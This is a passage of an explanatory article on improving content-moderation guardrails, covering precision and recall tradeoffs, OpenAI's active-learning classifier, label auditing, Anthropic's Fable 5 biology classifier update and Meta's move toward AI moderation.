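As with a higher threshold, the reversal rate falls while misses rise. F1 still improves, because the gain in precision outweighs the loss of recall, so a service that deploys any version with a higher F1 would deploy this one. The service might reasonably accept 1,000 more misses to avoid 3,960 wrongful flags, but it should make that choice knowingly.

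The service can use the silent run to estimate the trade with little reviewing. If the new version adds no flags, it drops 4,960 that the old version would have made, including 1,000 correct ones. Reviewers who read 200 of the dropped flags blind would find about 40 violations, and the service could then estimate that the new version misses roughly 720 to 1,270 more violations a day than the old one. A random sample of 1,000 messages from all the traffic would contain only one extra miss on average.

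But the silent run only compares the two versions, so it can't show violations that both pass, which can be the majority. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) puts the precision of Bluesky's labels at about 84% and their recall on a random sample at about 22%, so the service missed about 78% of the harmful posts in that sample. Retraining on the labelled posts could correct the 16% that were wrong, but would provide no examples of the violations that Bluesky missed. To get those examples, the service has to sample unflagged content and add the violations it finds to the training data.

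The training method can also discourage a guardrail from becoming too lenient. In a later training stage, the system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* penalises false negatives more heavily than false positives. This only discourages leniency towards the kinds of violation that appear in the guardrail's training data.

### What OpenAI measured in 2022

OpenAI's early moderation classifier shows how much the choice of training examples matters. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe choosing some production data for people to label at random, some from items with high scores for a type of violation, and some from items with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Choosing examples partly based on the current model's output is called active learning.

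To test it, the researchers trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples and then improved it over three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 items from OpenAI's traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The researchers chose those 2,000 by active learning in one version of the experiment and at random in the other.

About 40% of the items selected by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. Self-harm was rarer, and a batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 examples of it with active learning and two with random selection. After three rounds, the classifier trained by active learning was better in every category than the one trained on random items.

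High scores and uncertain scores both come from the model, so only the random items could reveal violations that it confidently passed.

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues added 60,000 labelled production examples to about 159,000 public and synthetic ones. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

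| Category | Without production examples | With production examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Harassment | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Self-harm | 0.09 | 0.62 |

These gains show that human labels on a service's own traffic can greatly improve its guardrail. But the production examples weren't only disagreements, so the experiment doesn't show how much reversals alone would have helped. The classifier is also much less capable than current models, which need fewer examples to learn a rule.

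#### Mistakes in the labels

The researchers also had to correct their annotators' mistakes. They periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model judge the half it hadn't seen. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the existing label, and auditors checked a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people relabelled all the flagged items.

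In this procedure, disagreement is a reason to check a label, not proof that either judge was wrong. The procedure can still miss an error that annotators made consistently, because both halves of the data would contain it and both models would learn it.

In routine audits at OpenAI, Markov and colleagues found simple agreement between annotators and auditors uninformative because nearly all the content was harmless. They instead checked ten items labelled as violations and ten high-scoring items in each category. While correcting the model, they could also retrain annotators on any category with poor results. They held regular meetings about ambiguous items and disagreements between annotators and auditors, and clarified the instructions afterwards.

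#### Learning a phrase instead of a rule

A guardrail can also learn a false pattern from correct labels. One version of OpenAI's model classified the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were violations. OpenAI addressed errors like this by adding synthetic sentences, some applying a negative description to a group of people and others applying the same description to an object, such as a blanket. The model could then learn that neither the description nor the group's name alone makes a sentence hateful.

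Training on reversals could make the guardrail miss real abuse. If most of the new examples containing "idiot" are jokes between friends, the guardrail may learn to treat the word as harmless. The service should add hostile uses of the same word along with the friendly ones, and test the new version on both.

### More recent experiments

Label quality can matter more than quantity. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes how Google Research, in its work on detecting unsafe ads, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers with 250 to 450 from experts, collected over five or six rounds. The experts concentrated on cases near the boundary between permitted and prohibited content, where the models struggled. Agreement with experts rose by 55–65% for the larger of two models, which had 3.25 billion parameters.

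That increase is relative, so it doesn't show how accurate the model became. The comparison also changed both who labeled the ads and which ads they labeled, so some of the gain may have come from using experts. Having experts label a few hundred random ads would have separated the two effects. Still, the result suggests that a service can improve a guardrail with a small amount of careful human work.

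*Lattice* (2026) reports an improvement without using disagreements with human reviewers. The system looked for conversations that a general safety classifier flagged but a chatbot's own guardrails passed, and found eight. It generated 24 variations on them to find where the guardrails failed, then made five updates. F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

Unlike reversals, these eight disagreements pointed to possible misses, so the researchers could use them to help the guardrails catch more. But the general classifier may have been wrong about some of them, and the system could not learn about violations that both automated checks missed. The final score may also overstate how well the updated guardrails would do on new conversations if the researchers measured it on the same ones that had exposed the gaps.

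### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal to release the model quickly. The classifiers diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

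Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. It quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update to its biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related diversions to a less capable model fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should notice the difference most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular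 design still go to the less capable model, which by then was Opus 5.

Anthropic had deliberately blocked nearly all biology at launch, so the filter was largely working as intended when it diverted the harmless requests that Anthropic describes as false positives. The policy was too broad for many users, and retraining the classifier to apply it more accurately would have kept most of the diversions. Anthropic therefore had to change the rules as well as the classifier.

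Anthropic does not state whether human reviewers labelled the new training data or the test conversations. At launch it said it would keep traffic for 30 days, partly to help find false positives, but the August announcement does not mention using that traffic. The update therefore can't show whether feeding reviewers' disagreements back to the classifier improves it.

Anthropic also gives no recall figure. It says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, meaning research that could serve either good or harmful ends. Without a number, an 85% fall in diversions is compatible with very different results. Suppose the launch filter diverted 10,000 biology requests, 100 of them dangerous. (These figures are invented.)

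| | Launch filter | Better filter | Filter switched off for a random 85% of requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests diverted | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Dangerous requests diverted | 100 | 98 | 15 |
| Dangerous requests passed | 0 | 2 | 85 |

Both updates reduce diversions by 85%, but one still catches 98% of dangerous requests and the other only 15%. Anthropic's update was surely much closer to the better filter, since it targeted harmless questions and the company checked harmful ones. But outsiders can't tell how much its recall fell, if at all. The June launch post was more specific about cybersecurity, where an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests.

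*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that would fill this gap: the share of exchanges in which the user sees a relevant and harmless answer, and the share in which the user sees a harmful one. Publishing both for Fable 5, before and after the update, would show whether users got more help without seeing more harmful answers. The first measure would also count in the filter's favor the useful answers that people still receive from the less capable model after a diversion.

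### When fewer people correct the guardrail

Meta has been cutting the number of people who could supply such corrections. In November 2026, employees told the *Guardian* that "skeleton teams" were now moderating its platforms. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré reports that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another employee said that human reviewers were "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions, and staff reported that users now had more trouble getting mistakes fixed.

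Meta denied that its moderation was failing. It cited its own tests, in which AI made fewer mistakes than people, and said users could still appeal. The employees' accounts don't establish that errors have increased across Meta's platforms. But even if the new systems are more accurate on average, Meta will have fewer human decisions for finding and correcting the remaining errors.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites *Financial Times* reporting that Meta planned to have language models handle more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, up from about half overall. If people's share of reviews fell from 50% to 10%, they would make 80% fewer corrections. The number of human reversals would fall by about as much, even if the guardrail's error rate stayed the same.

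heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Old decisions become less useful as rules and slang change. If models also make most of the new decisions, later models may learn earlier models' mistakes.

Meta may not need as many reviewers as before. Google's experiment suggests that a few hundred expert labels can be more useful than many thousands of ordinary ones. A smaller staff could therefore provide enough corrections if experienced people checked well-chosen samples, including unflagged posts, in every major language. The risk of too few corrections is greatest in languages where few reviewers remain.

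Appeals can replace only part of what is lost. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million posts and restores 47,000 on appeal, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided the appeals were justified under the original rules and evidence. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target unless more than 36% of those successful appeals were undeserved.

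This works even if few users appeal, because mistakes that nobody appeals can only add to the total. Confirmed user reports give a similar minimum for missed violations. But a low minimum doesn't mean that errors are rare, as Agarwal and colleagues emphasise. If appealing has become harder, as Meta's employees say, the number of successful appeals could fall while wrongful removals stayed the same or rose.
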